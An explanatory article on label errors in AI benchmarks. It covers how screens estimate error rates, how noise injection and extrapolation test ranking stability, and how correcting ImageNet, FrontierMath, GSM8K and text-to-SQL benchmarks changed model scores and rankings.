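Guo used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to measure how strongly such filtering concentrates wrong labels. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 28% among the quarter of images whose original label one ResNet-50 network fails to predict, and to 61% among the 1,892 images whose original label none of the 66 tested classifiers predicts. Each time a stricter filter halves the number of images, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4.

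Only 11% of the images in the strictest group are the kind a benchmark maker would hope to find, with a correct label and a single object that none of the models can identify. Many of the others are correctly labeled but show several objects, so a model can name an object in the image and still get no credit.

### Why precision alone can't give an error rate

Audits that use a screen usually report its *precision*, the share of flagged items that turn out to be faulty. They less often report its *recall*, the share of all faulty items that it flags. An error rate requires both. The items that are flagged and faulty make up the flagged share times the precision, and they also make up the true error rate times the recall. Therefore

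**error rate = flagged share × precision / recall**

If an auditor checks the 50 most suspicious of 1,000 questions and finds 42 faulty, the precision of the screen is 84%. The error rate across all 1,000 questions is 4.2% if the screen found every fault and 42% if it found a tenth of them.

#### Unusual patterns of answers

The 84% figure comes from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Their screen uses the answers of 40 to 91 models per benchmark. If a total score summarizes ability well, models that answer one sound question correctly should also tend to do well on the others. A wrong key breaks this pattern, because the grader rejects the strong models' answers while a few weak models match the key by mistake. The screen measures how strongly success on each question correlates with success on the rest, and experts check the 50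 questions with the most suspicious results.

The 84% figure (42 faulty questions out of 50) is the best result across nine benchmarks, not the average. It counts ambiguous questions and grading faults as well as wrong answer keys.

Recall is harder to measure. On GSM8K, Truong and colleagues compared their flags with 88 questions that an earlier review had found invalid. A list of 50 flags can include at most 57% of these. The rate of detection fell quickly further down the list, and no single version of the method found all 88. The expert also confirmed 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had missed, so the list of 88 was incomplete.

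The correlation method can't flag a question that every model gets wrong, because a correlation requires some variation in the results. A unanimity screen is designed to find those questions, so the two work well together. The correlation method can also flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark.

#### An AI agent that reads the task files

Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI auditor that reads each task's instructions, tests and reference answer, and reports faults with supporting evidence. It doesn't need other models' answers. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks.

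The researchers checked 56 of these major findings by hand and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly. To measure recall, they used 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. The agent had found 14 of them (67%).

It is tempting to put these numbers into the formula.

| Assumed recall | Implied share of faulty tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19% |
| 67% | 28% |
| 40% | 47% |

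None of these is a sound estimate, because the three inputs come from different sets of benchmarks. The 25.7% covers 168 benchmarks. The precision comes from findings in 12 prominent ones, and the recall comes from a single benchmark on which the agent could also read recordings of earlier attempts at the tasks. The samples are also small, so the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 83%. Even a perfect estimate would include faults other than label errors.

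#### Comparing the screens

The recall figures for Guo in this table follow from the shares of images and wrong labels given above.

| Source | What the screen flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | MMLU keys that twelve models unanimously reject | At least 91% | 40% |
| Guo | ImageNet labels that none of 66 classifiers match | 61% | About 21% |
| Guo | ImageNet labels that one classifier doesn't match | 28% | Roughly 60% |
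| Truong and colleagues | The 50 questions with the most unusual answer patterns | Up to 84% | At most 57% on GSM8K |
| Wang and colleagues | Tasks that an AI agent judges faulty | 73% | 67%, on one benchmark |

The two ImageNet rows show the usual trade-off between precision and recall. When the screen requires every classifier to fail, its precision more than doubles, but it misses about four in five wrong labels. Someone who wants to repair as many labels as possible with little expert time may reasonably accept that, but it rules out using the screen to estimate how many labels are wrong.

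Recall measured on one dataset may also be useless for another. Guo had two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for wrong labels, and counted a label as wrong if both rejected it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had failed to match, the judges found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusual photographs, they rejected only 4% of labels. Correcting for the share of wrong labels they had missed on the ImageNet images gave an error rate of 0% to 3%. The volunteer then checked 200 of the photographs and could decide on 140. Of these, 14 (10%) had wrong labels, and the judges had caught one of them.

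## Injecting noise to test how sensitive a result is

An auditor can use an audit sample to estimate how many labels are wrong, then use *noise injection* to test whether that many errors could change a benchmark's results. The auditor deliberately changes some gold labels, scores the models' existing answers against the altered key, and compares the results with the original ones. The test takes little work because it needs no new model answers and no experts. Its results depend heavily on which labels the auditor changes and what the new labels are.

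### The procedure

1. Choose a flip rate close to the estimated label error rate, and repeat the test at the upper end of its confidence interval. After an audit that found 8 errors in 200 items, these rates would be 4% and 7.7%.
2. Choose a rule for which labels change and what they change to.
3. Apply the rule at random and rescore every model. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000, with new random draws.
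4. Report the change in each model's score, the rank correlation between the old and new orders, and the number of model pairs that swap places.

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so one swap gives a correlation of 0.97 and nine swaps give 0.73.

An auditor can also report how often two models of particular interest keep their order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of leaderboards judged by language models, calls two neighboring models indistinguishable if their order holds in fewer than 95% of 20,000 resamples. Each resample redraws both the questions and the judge's verdicts, so the measure includes the uncertainty from the limited number of questions.

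### Which labels to flip

Suppose two models answer 1,000 four-option questions. Both are right on 840, only model A is right on 60, only model B on 30, and both are wrong on 70. Model A therefore scores 90% and model B 87%. The table shows the average result of flipping 60 labels under four rules.

| Rule for the 60 flips | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 90.0% | 87.0% | 3.0 points |
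| Any question, any wrong answer | 84.8% | 82.0% | 2.8 points |
| Any question, most popular wrong answer | 84.9% | 82.2% | 2.7 points |
| Only questions that at least one model missed | 89.0% | 87.5% | 1.5 points |
| Only questions that A alone got right, changed to B's answer | 84.0% | 93.0% | −9.0 points |

Uniform flips (second row) lower both scores by about 5 points but shrink the lead only slightly, to 0.92 of its original size, as random label errors do. Changing the label to a popular wrong answer is more realistic, since annotators' mistakes tend to be plausible. If half of each model's wrong answers match the new label, as in the third row, the weaker model gets a little more undeserved credit.

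When the flips fall only on hard questions, the scores barely change, but the lead halves. More than a third of the 160 hard questions have a wrong key, and only the hard questions separate the two models. An auditor who looked only at the change in scores would wrongly conclude that these errors were harmless.

The last rule gives the worst case. Each flip takes a point from A and gives one to B, so 16 flips are enough to put B ahead. In general, the smallest number of flips that can reverse a pair's order is just over half the lead. Here, 16 flips are 1.6% of the questions, far below a label error rate of 6%.

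An auditor can use the errors found in an audit to choose between these rules, because label problems don't always concentrate on hard items. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers' and experts' labels in MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. The two groups' majority labels differed on 48% to 51% of items, whether the two chatbots were close in quality or far apart.

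### Shared and separate flips

A wrong answer key affects every model, so an auditor simulating one should score all models against the same altered key. Altering a new random set of labels for each model would exaggerate the effect on the ranking.

In the example above, suppose each label has a 6% chance of changing to a random wrong answer. With shared flips, A's lead varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, because a flip usually makes both models lose credit for the same question. With separate flips, the standard deviation is about 1.0. If A's true lead were one point instead of three and the models still differed on 90 questions, separate flips would reverse the order in nearly one draw in five, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for shared flips.

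Flipping verdicts separately for each model is appropriate when a fallible grader, such as a language model that grades essays, judges each answer individually, because the grader may misjudge one model's answer and not another's.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates the quality of benchmarks, adds random noise directly to the scores. The ratings change little, with a rank correlation above 0.95 until the standard deviation of the noise exceeds 0.05. But this noise is separate for each score, so it can't represent an error in the answer key that makes every model lose a point.

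Zhou and colleagues used a formula instead of a simulation to test the ranking on BIRD, the database query benchmark. Correcting one of its 1,534 tasks changes the gap between two systems by at most two tasks. They assumed that each of the estimated 564 errors causes this maximum change in a random direction. The gap then has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and a system needs a lead of 5.09 points for 95% confidence that it is better. The top system did not lead any of the next 20 by that much.

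Zhou and colleagues call their standard deviation an upper bound, since corrections tend to affect similar systems in the same way. The bound holds only if the errors don't favor one system. If all 564 errors favored the same system, the gap could be off by 74 points. If the errors favor neither system, a threshold of 5.09 points is probably much too strict, because many corrections change both systems' results in the same way or change neither.

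Their own check fits this second criticism. If the noise were as large as they assume, the rankings of the top 30 systems on the public tasks and on BIRD's hidden test should correlate at about 0.41, but the actual correlation is 0.66. They suggest the hidden test may contain similar label errors, but acknowledge that their formula may overstate the noise.

### The test on BigO(Bench)

*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most thorough injection tests. The benchmark is about *complexity*, meaning how fast a program's running time or memory use grows with its input. An O(1) program needs the same amount however long the input is. When the input doubles, an O(n) program needs twice as much and an O(n²) program needs four times as much.

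The labels come from an automatic tool that runs each program on inputs of increasing size and fits a curve to the measurements. Human reviewers agreed with 84% of the 125 time labels they checked and 82% of the 125 memory labels.

The benchmark has two main tasks, and the tool's mistakes affect them differently:

- In *prediction*, a model states the complexity of an existing program. The tool's label for that program is the gold label, so a mistake is shared by all models.
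- In *generation*, a model writes a program with a requested complexity. The tool measures each new program, so its random mistakes are separate for each model.

For prediction, Chambon and colleagues aimed to flip 15% of the labels, close to the 16% disagreement with humans on time complexity. For generation, they used 3%, which is about how often any two runs of the tool gave different classes when they ran it three times on the same 12,800 programs.

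They flipped labels in three ways. *Random* flips could change a label to any other class, *pessimistic* flips moved it one step slower, and *optimistic* flips moved it one step faster. A label already at the end of the scale sometimes could not be moved, so the actual flip rates were often lower than planned. The team repeated each test 1,000 times, and resampled the problems to separate the effect of the flips from ordinary sampling error.

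| Task | Flips | Actual rate | Change in models' scores, relative to the original | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, time | Random | 2.9% | −2.9% for all | 1 of 66 |
| | Pessimistic | 2.3% | −2.3% to −2.1% | 2 of 66 |
| | Optimistic | 2.2% | −2.4% to −1.9% | 1 of 66 |
| Generation, memory | Random | 2.7% | −2.9% to −2.6% | 0 of 66 |
| | Pessimistic | 2.3% | −2.9% to −1.3% | 2 of 66 |
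| | Optimistic | 1.2% | −1.7% to −0.6% | 1 of 66 |
| Prediction, time | Random | 15.1% | −14.3% to −13.7% | 0 of 45 |
| | Pessimistic | 11.1% | −13.3% to −12.3% | 0 of 45 |
| | Optimistic | 13.7% | −13.5% to −11.4% | 2 of 45 |
| Prediction, memory | Random | 15.1% | −11.2% to −8.9% | 0 of 66 |
| | Pessimistic | 11.8% | −12.9% to −11.4% | 3 of 66 |
| | Optimistic | 11.5% | −6.7% to +5.0% | 9 of 66 |

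The tests compare twelve models, except for time prediction, which has ten. In eleven of the twelve rows, all the models lose nearly the same fraction of their scores, so only models whose scores were already close can swap ranks. The random rows also match the formula for random label errors, which predicts a relative fall of 14% for a model that scores 58% on the 11 time classes and 10.5% for one that scores 45% on the five memory classes.

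Raising the rate for generation to 15% still reversed the order of at most 3 of 66 model pairs. When Chambon and colleagues treated the shared prediction errors as separate for each model, the standard deviation of the gap between two models grew by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

They also found that label noise adds less uncertainty to a model's score than having only about 310 problems does. For time generation, the choice of problems gives the score a standard deviation of 1.23 points, and 3% label noise adds 0.07. For time prediction, the figures are closer, at 1.89 and 1.10.

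#### The exception in memory prediction

In the last row of the table, Llama 4 Scout gains 5.0% while Qwen3 32B loses 6.7%. When Llama 4 Scout misses a label, its estimate of memory use is one step too low in 59.7% of cases, compared with 40.9% for Qwen3 32B. Optimistic flips lower the labels by one step, often from O(n) to O(1), so they turn many of Llama 4 Scout's mistakes into matches.

Chambon and colleagues accept that this ranking should be treated with more caution, and note that its top four models were already within about 3 points of each other. They consider the benchmark's other comparisons robust, partly because the models never trained on the tool's labels and so couldn't have learned its mistakes. But Llama 4 Scout benefits from the flips without having seen the altered labels, because it tends to underestimate in a way that happens to match them.

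Conversely, if the tool often labels O(1) programs as O(n), correcting those labels would raise Llama 4 Scout's score. The human check covers too few programs to rule this out. It found 84% agreement on 125 labels, so the true disagreement rate could be from about 11% to 23%, and a flip rate of 15% isn't especially cautious.

### What a stable ranking can hide

A ranking that doesn't change under injected noise may be stable only because it contains few models. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by the crowd workers' labels and then by the experts'. The two rankings were identical, even though the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items where each group was unanimous.

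Switching from one group to the other changed the models' win rates by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The two closest models were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimated a 38% chance that they would swap places. Jha then calculated how often the same changes would change at least one model's rank if a leaderboard had more models in the same range of scores.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one model moves |
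|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

These figures assume evenly spaced models whose changes are independent, but resampling the real data for six models also gave 28%. A rank correlation of 1.00 therefore means little unless the number of models and the gaps between them are also known.

A shift that affects every model can also leave the ranking unchanged. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models correctly identify when to act, using 1,880 yes/no questions such as whether to put a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule scores how much the tool would help on a scale from −3 to 3, and the right answer is "yes" if the score is above zero. The rule relies on language models' estimates of each tool's strength, which has three levels.

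A language model from another family repeated 150 of these estimates and chose a different level for 32.7%. Dong and colleagues therefore changed the level of 32.7% of the tools at random. They also tried changes that followed the actual pattern of disagreement, in which the other model always moved tools to the middle level. A third kind of change used a stronger version of that pattern. They drew each kind of change 300 times.

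| Changes to the tool levels | Right answers that changed | Typical rank correlation | Average shift in the models' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 0.99 or higher | −0.19 |
| Following the actual disagreements | 15.7% | 0.99 or higher | −0.21 |
| Stronger version | 26.0% | 0.98 or higher | −0.39 |

The threshold is how helpful a tool must be before a model says "yes" at least half the time. Noise hardly changed the order of the models, but it lowered the thresholds, which makes models look readier to act than they are. Errors in the tool levels therefore can't easily explain the main finding, that most models are too reluctant to act. The direction of the shift is more useful than the rank correlation for checking whether such errors could explain the finding.

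### Extrapolating back to zero noise

The original labels already contain errors, so injecting noise measures how a result changes when noisy labels become noisier. If the injected errors resemble the existing ones, an auditor can use that change to estimate what the result would be with error-free labels.

The earlier model, which has a true accuracy of 95% on four-option questions, scores 0.894 when 6% of the labels are wrong at random. The auditor knows only this score and the estimated error rate of 6%. Flipping a further 6% of the labels at random lowers the score to about 0.842, a fall of 0.052. If the first 6% of errors lowered the score by the same amount, the model would score 0.894 + 0.052, or about 0.946, with correct labels.

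The straight line gives slightly less than 0.95 because the second round of flips lowers the score less than the first. Some of its flips land on labels that are already wrong, and can correct them. A further round lowers the score to 0.795, and a quadratic curve through all three scores extrapolates to 0.950.

Statisticians call this method *simulation–extrapolation*, or SIMEX. Cook and Stefanski introduced it in 1994 for errors in numerical measurements. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) describes it as simulating data with larger errors and extrapolating the trend back to no error. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) credits Küchenhoff and colleagues with a 2006 version for categorical data, which uses a table of how often each true category receives each label.

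The extrapolated estimate depends on which curve is used. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) recommends a quadratic curve over a straight line, but *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that analysts would have to estimate the right shape in most settings. For accuracy under uniform flips, an auditor can avoid choosing a curve by solving the formula directly for *a*. Extrapolation is more useful for measures such as F1, or for flip rules that have no simple formula.

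The estimated error rate matters even more than the curve. Suppose the 6% comes from an audit that found 12 errors in 200 items. Its interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%, which corresponds to true accuracies from 92.6% to 99.5%. Only a larger audit, not more simulated flips, can narrow that range.

### Random flips understate systematic errors

Extrapolation fails if the real errors are systematic and the injected ones are random. In the earlier comparison of two models on a benchmark with 6% label errors, model B was less accurate than model A but scored 3 points higher. Assuming four options and uniform errors, extrapolation would estimate 93.0% for A and 96.3% for B, increasing B's lead to 3.3 points.

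Repeating the injection thousands of times doesn't help, because random flips affect the two models almost equally. A and B would keep their wrong order in nearly every draw, and the ranking would look very robust.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* drew attention to this problem in 2021 by studying real errors instead of artificial ones. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched for these errors in ten datasets using a method called *confident learning*. A classifier gives each item a probability for every class, without having trained on that item's label. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how many items of each class are labeled as another class. It then flags that many items, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeds that of the given label.

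Five online workers reviewed each flagged item and chose the original label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. For two very large datasets, they reviewed only a sample. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label alone. On average, this confirmed 51% of the flags and gave an error rate of at least 3.3%. Rates for individual datasets ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

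These rates are lower limits because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, more than half of them on images where both of the offered labels were valid. Including such cases would raise ImageNet's rate from about 6% to nearly 20%.

To simulate a noisier benchmark, the researchers kept the real errors and randomly removed correctly labeled images. They scored the classifiers on the corrected labels. The paper reports that on ImageNet, the ResNet-18 network overtook the larger ResNet-50 when the share of originally mislabeled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after the share rose by 5 percentage points. The larger networks still tended to score higher on the original labels, so someone choosing by those scores could pick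 the worse network.

The 9% figure is hard to reconcile with the networks' accuracies. On the originally mislabeled images, ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 by 8.7 points. If the two tied when such images made up 9% of the test set, ResNet-50 would lead by only about 0.9 points on the other images. Its usual lead on ImageNet is about 6 points, and with that lead the tie would come at about 40%. A high enough share of mislabeled images would still reverse the ranking, but ImageNet is probably further from that point than the paper suggests.

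A more realistic injection would copy the errors found in an audit. If most of them come from outdated medical guidelines, for example, the auditor can change other labels to the outdated answer instead of a random one. Injected errors can still miss a link between the real errors and one particular model, so correcting the labels is the stronger test. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between rankings before and after the labels were corrected, whereas random flips in BigO(Bench) never swapped more than one pair of models.

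## What happened when real benchmarks were corrected

Noise injection only estimates how correcting labels would change results. Teams have corrected several well-known benchmarks and rescored models on them. Scores changed in every case, but model rankings barely changed on some benchmarks and changed a great deal on others.

The identity s − a = e(m − c) explains the difference. Writing it for two models, A and B, and subtracting gives

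**distortion of A's lead = e × [(m_A − c_A) − (m_B − c_B)]**

If wrong labels affect both models alike, the bracket is close to zero and the models keep their order even when the label error rate is high. The order changes when the distortion is larger than the true lead. This can happen because the models behave differently on mislabeled items, or because their true scores are so close that a slight difference in behavior is enough.

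### FrontierMath: higher scores in a similar order

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

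| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final 42% is higher than the share the AI review flagged. Either the human reviewers found errors the AI had missed, or they also counted less serious ones.

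After FrontierMath was corrected, scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to the news aggregator backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The answer format probably explains much of why the rankings were stable. A model submits a short program that returns an exact answer, often a whole number. One public problem, which Epoch AI later found it had misstated, had the answer 281718171540. A model that makes a mistake has almost no chance of matching an incorrect answer key this specific, so m is close to zero.

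When m is zero, a model's recorded score is its success rate on the sound problems multiplied by 1 − e. In Tiers 1–3, a 7-point lead on the sound problems would therefore have appeared as a 4-point lead. Correction widens the gaps again, but it changes the models' ranking only if some models do unusually well or badly on the repaired problems.

Scores could rise a lot once the flawed problems are repaired. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the old Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. If all its points came from the sound problems, it solved about 66% of those. Solving the repaired problems at the same rate would then raise its score by 28 points. The rise would be smaller if it had also earned points on problems whose errors didn't affect the answer.

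OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models could in principle have gained an advantage by learning wrong answers from the answer key. If they had, they should have fallen in the ranking after the correction. The order stayed broadly similar, so there is no sign of this.

For Tier 4, a similar order is weak evidence because the tier has so few problems. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, so scores are based on the other 41, each worth 2.4 percentage points. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 8 points, so two models several points apart could easily rank in the opposite order on a different set of problems.

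The medical audit in *From Small to Large* also left the order of its twelve models almost unchanged, although every score rose.

### When the leaders are close together

GSM8K had far fewer faulty questions than FrontierMath, but revising it moved one model much further in the rankings. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top afterwards. The lab gives an error rate of up to 5%, but also counts 88 invalid questions out of 997, which is 8.8%.

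GSM8K is so easy for current models that the faulty questions can account for most of the differences between their scores. Suppose two models each answer 882 of the 909 sound questions correctly, or 97%. One gets credit on 10 of the 88 invalid questions and the other on 50. Their overall scores are 89.5% and 93.5%, and the entire gap comes from the invalid questions. If most models on the leaderboard score within that range, the first model will appear near the bottom until someone removes the 88 questions.

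DeepSeek-R1 may have lost most of its points because of how it formatted its answers, rather than because the answer keys were wrong. When the same team checked 100 GSM8K questions, 28 of the 30 faults were in the grading. If formatting was the cause, correcting the answer keys alone would have left DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom.

ImageNet provides more precise evidence of how far ahead a model can be and still fall behind another once the labels are corrected. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 validation images. They worked through groups of related categories, drew a box around each object that stands out at first glance, and revised the category definitions as problems came up.

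Reviewers who relabeled ImageNet images found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category. Under the new labels, a model gets credit for naming any of them.

The table gives scores for ten models on the 48,114 images that show at least one category. "Supervised" models learned from ImageNet-style category labels, "image–text" models learned to match pictures with text, and "chat" models are language models that accept images.

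| Model | Type | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 |
| EffNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% | 2 | 2 |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3 | 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image–text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5 | 7 |
| SigLIP2 | Image–text | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6 | 4 |
| SigLIP | Image–text | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7 | 6 |
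| GPT-5.4 | Chat | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Chat | 71.0% | 77.0% | 9 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 | Chat | 69.5% | 74.9% | 10 | 10 |

Four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. In all four, an image–text model overtook a supervised model that had led it by 1.6 points or less. The chat models gained the most, 5 to 6 points, but didn't move up in the ranking because the best of them had been 12 points behind the next model up.

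### Errors that match a model's habits

Correcting the labels raised EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points, because a large gain and a large loss nearly cancelled out. On the 4,150 images where the old label was wrong and a right one exists, EVA-02 answers correctly 34% of the time, which added 2.9 points. It must therefore have lost at least 2.85 points on the same images, because some of its answers there had matched the old wrong labels. This means it had matched the wrong label on at least a third of these images, far more often than random mistakes would have.

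EVA-02 has probably learned some of the annotators' habits, as NASNet-large seems to have done, because ImageNet's makers collected the training and test labels in much the same way. GPT-5.4 is right more often on the mislabeled images (44%) and gained 5.1 points overall.

Part of the shift towards image–text models may have other explanations. The annotators weren't wildlife experts, and some of the old labels they replaced may have been right. They also saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, an image–text model, so anchoring could have moved the new labels towards the answers such models give. Volkov and colleagues made the suggestions optional and hid which model they came from, but accept that the suggestions may have influenced the annotators.

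The scoring rule also matters, because accepting any of several labels is more lenient than the old rule. Volkov and colleagues also scored models on 38,628 cropped images that each contain exactly one annotated object. SigLIP2-g leads EVA-02 on these crops by 78.9% to 77.8%, and the model in first place differs from the one under the lenient rule. Cropping also removes background that supervised networks seem to rely on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lenient rule.

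Annotators' repeated mistakes had a much larger effect on benchmarks for turning questions into SQL. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and colleagues used an AI agent to test each gold query against its database and report problems. Two researchers then independently checked each report, and the team looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions in a subset of BIRD (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). One Spider query, for instance, swaps longitude and latitude.

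Both counts include ambiguous questions and misleading hints as well as wrong queries. The Spider figure is for the benchmark as it stood in August 2025. Its makers updated the gold queries that October.

To measure how the errors affected the leaderboard, Jin and colleagues drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong, so the average score rose by 8.4 points, but the change varied widely between systems.

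| System | Old rank | New rank | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 | Down |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 | Down |
| GSR | 4 | 13 | +3% |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) | +27% |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) | +31% |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 | +29% |

GSR fell nine places although its score rose, because most of the other systems gained far more.

A repeated annotation mistake can change the measured gap between two systems. An SQL query that counts people will count someone with three rows in the table three times unless it includes the word DISTINCT. In five of the questions on which CHESS gained a point after correction, the annotators had left DISTINCT out, so CHESS had lost credit for a correct count. On two of these questions, a fine-tuned model called CodeS had made the same mistake as the annotators and got a point for it. Correcting just those two questions shifts the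 gap between the systems by 4 points in CHESS's favor on a 100-question test.

This habit accounts for only part of CodeS's fall from 56% to 52%. Of the 13 answers that went from right to wrong, ten were on questions where the team had also reworded the question or its hint. CodeS had to generate new queries for those, and the new wording may have been harder for it.

The share of faulty items was similar in FrontierMath (42%) and in the BIRD sample (48%), so it can't explain why the corrections changed one ranking and not the other. Wrong answer keys almost never gave a model undeserved credit in FrontierMath, but they often did in BIRD, and more often for some systems than for others.

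### How far to trust a corrected ranking

A ranking based on 100 questions is uncertain even if every label is right. To check how much this mattered, Jin and colleagues compared the ranking from the 100 questions with the ranking from the full set, both before any correction, and found a correlation of 0.85. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32, so sampling error probably doesn't explain most of the reordering. But with just 16 systems, the 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be moderately strong.

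Running the systems again also added some noise. CHESS went from wrong to right on 26 questions, but its score rose by only 19 points, so it must have gone from right to wrong on seven others. The team had corrected only four of those seven. The other three losses may come from chance differences between runs, or from a database description that the team had also fixed.

The ranking also depends on what the team chooses to correct. When people corrected only the gold queries and left unclear questions unchanged, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after full correction. When the AI agent corrected the queries, the correlation was 0.73. Two reasonable corrections of the same 100 questions can put the systems in noticeably different orders, so an auditor should say exactly which parts of the items changed.

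One kind of repair made little difference to the rankings. A wrong query sometimes returns the right result by luck, and for six questions the team changed the database to prevent this. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that simply sorts them puts "11:00" before "2:05", but it still finds the slowest lap if every lap takes less than ten minutes. The team added an 11-minute lap so that this query would fail. Rankings with and without the database changes had a correlation of 0.95.

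### How large a lead BIRD's errors could produce

The 5.09-point threshold that Zhou and colleagues calculated for BIRD is based on the assumption that each correction changes the gap between two systems' scores by the largest possible amount, in a random direction and independently of other corrections. The results for the 16 systems provide a rough test of these assumptions.

If each of the 48 corrections had caused the largest possible swing, the change in the gap between two systems would have had a standard deviation of 13.9 points. A typical system's result changed on only about 24 questions, and independent changes at that rate would give a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Scores actually changed by about −4 to +19 points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 9 points for the change in the gap. The last column applies each figure to the whole of BIRD.

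| Assumption | Standard deviation of the gap's change, 100 questions | Lead needed on all of BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Every correction causes the largest possible swing | 13.9 points | 5.1 points |
| Results change as often as they did in the test, independently | 6.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Gaps change as much as they did in the test | About 9 points | About 3.4 points |

The assumption about the size of the swings therefore makes the threshold too high, but the assumption of independence can make it too low. If annotators repeat a mistake such as the missing DISTINCT, every instance of it favors the same systems, and adding more questions doesn't average out the effect. The last two thresholds in the table can also be too low for this reason, because scaling them up to the full benchmark assumes independence.

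The formula also assumes that the errors favor neither system, which is doubtful for a system at the top. Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL had the two highest scores before correction, and both lost points while the average system gained 8.4. Each also had 14 answers go from right to wrong, the most of any system. Some decline is expected among the leaders on a flawed benchmark, because a system is more likely to rank first if the errors happen to favor it. Zhou and colleagues use the threshold to compare the top system with the next 20, which is the comparison this problem affects most.

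A 4-point lead may be real if the two systems make similar mistakes, and a 6-point lead may disappear if the leader shares the annotators' habits, so 5.09 points is not a firm boundary between real and false leads. The exact boundary matters less for the top systems on BIRD, because only 1 to 3 points separate them, which is less than the errors could plausibly produce.

### Benchmarks built on ImageNet

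Many other test sets use ImageNet's images or categories, and errors can carry over to them. Volkov and colleagues estimated how often such errors occur in six sets that apply ImageNet's categories to new images. They looked only at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g give the same answer, and counted how often the shared answer differs from the label. It differs for 2% to 5% of such images on ImageNet with the new labels, depending on which categories are included, and for 5% to 15% on the derived sets, or 1.7 to 5.8 times as often.

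These ratios compare the derived sets with ImageNet's corrected labels, where most of the remaining disagreements should be the models' own mistakes. They don't mean that the derived sets have label error rates of 20% to 70%, which would be 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's original rate of 12%.

Volkov and colleagues treat the excess over that baseline as a minimum number of wrong labels:

| Test set | Images | Minimum number of wrong labels | Share |
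|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers get wrong) | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
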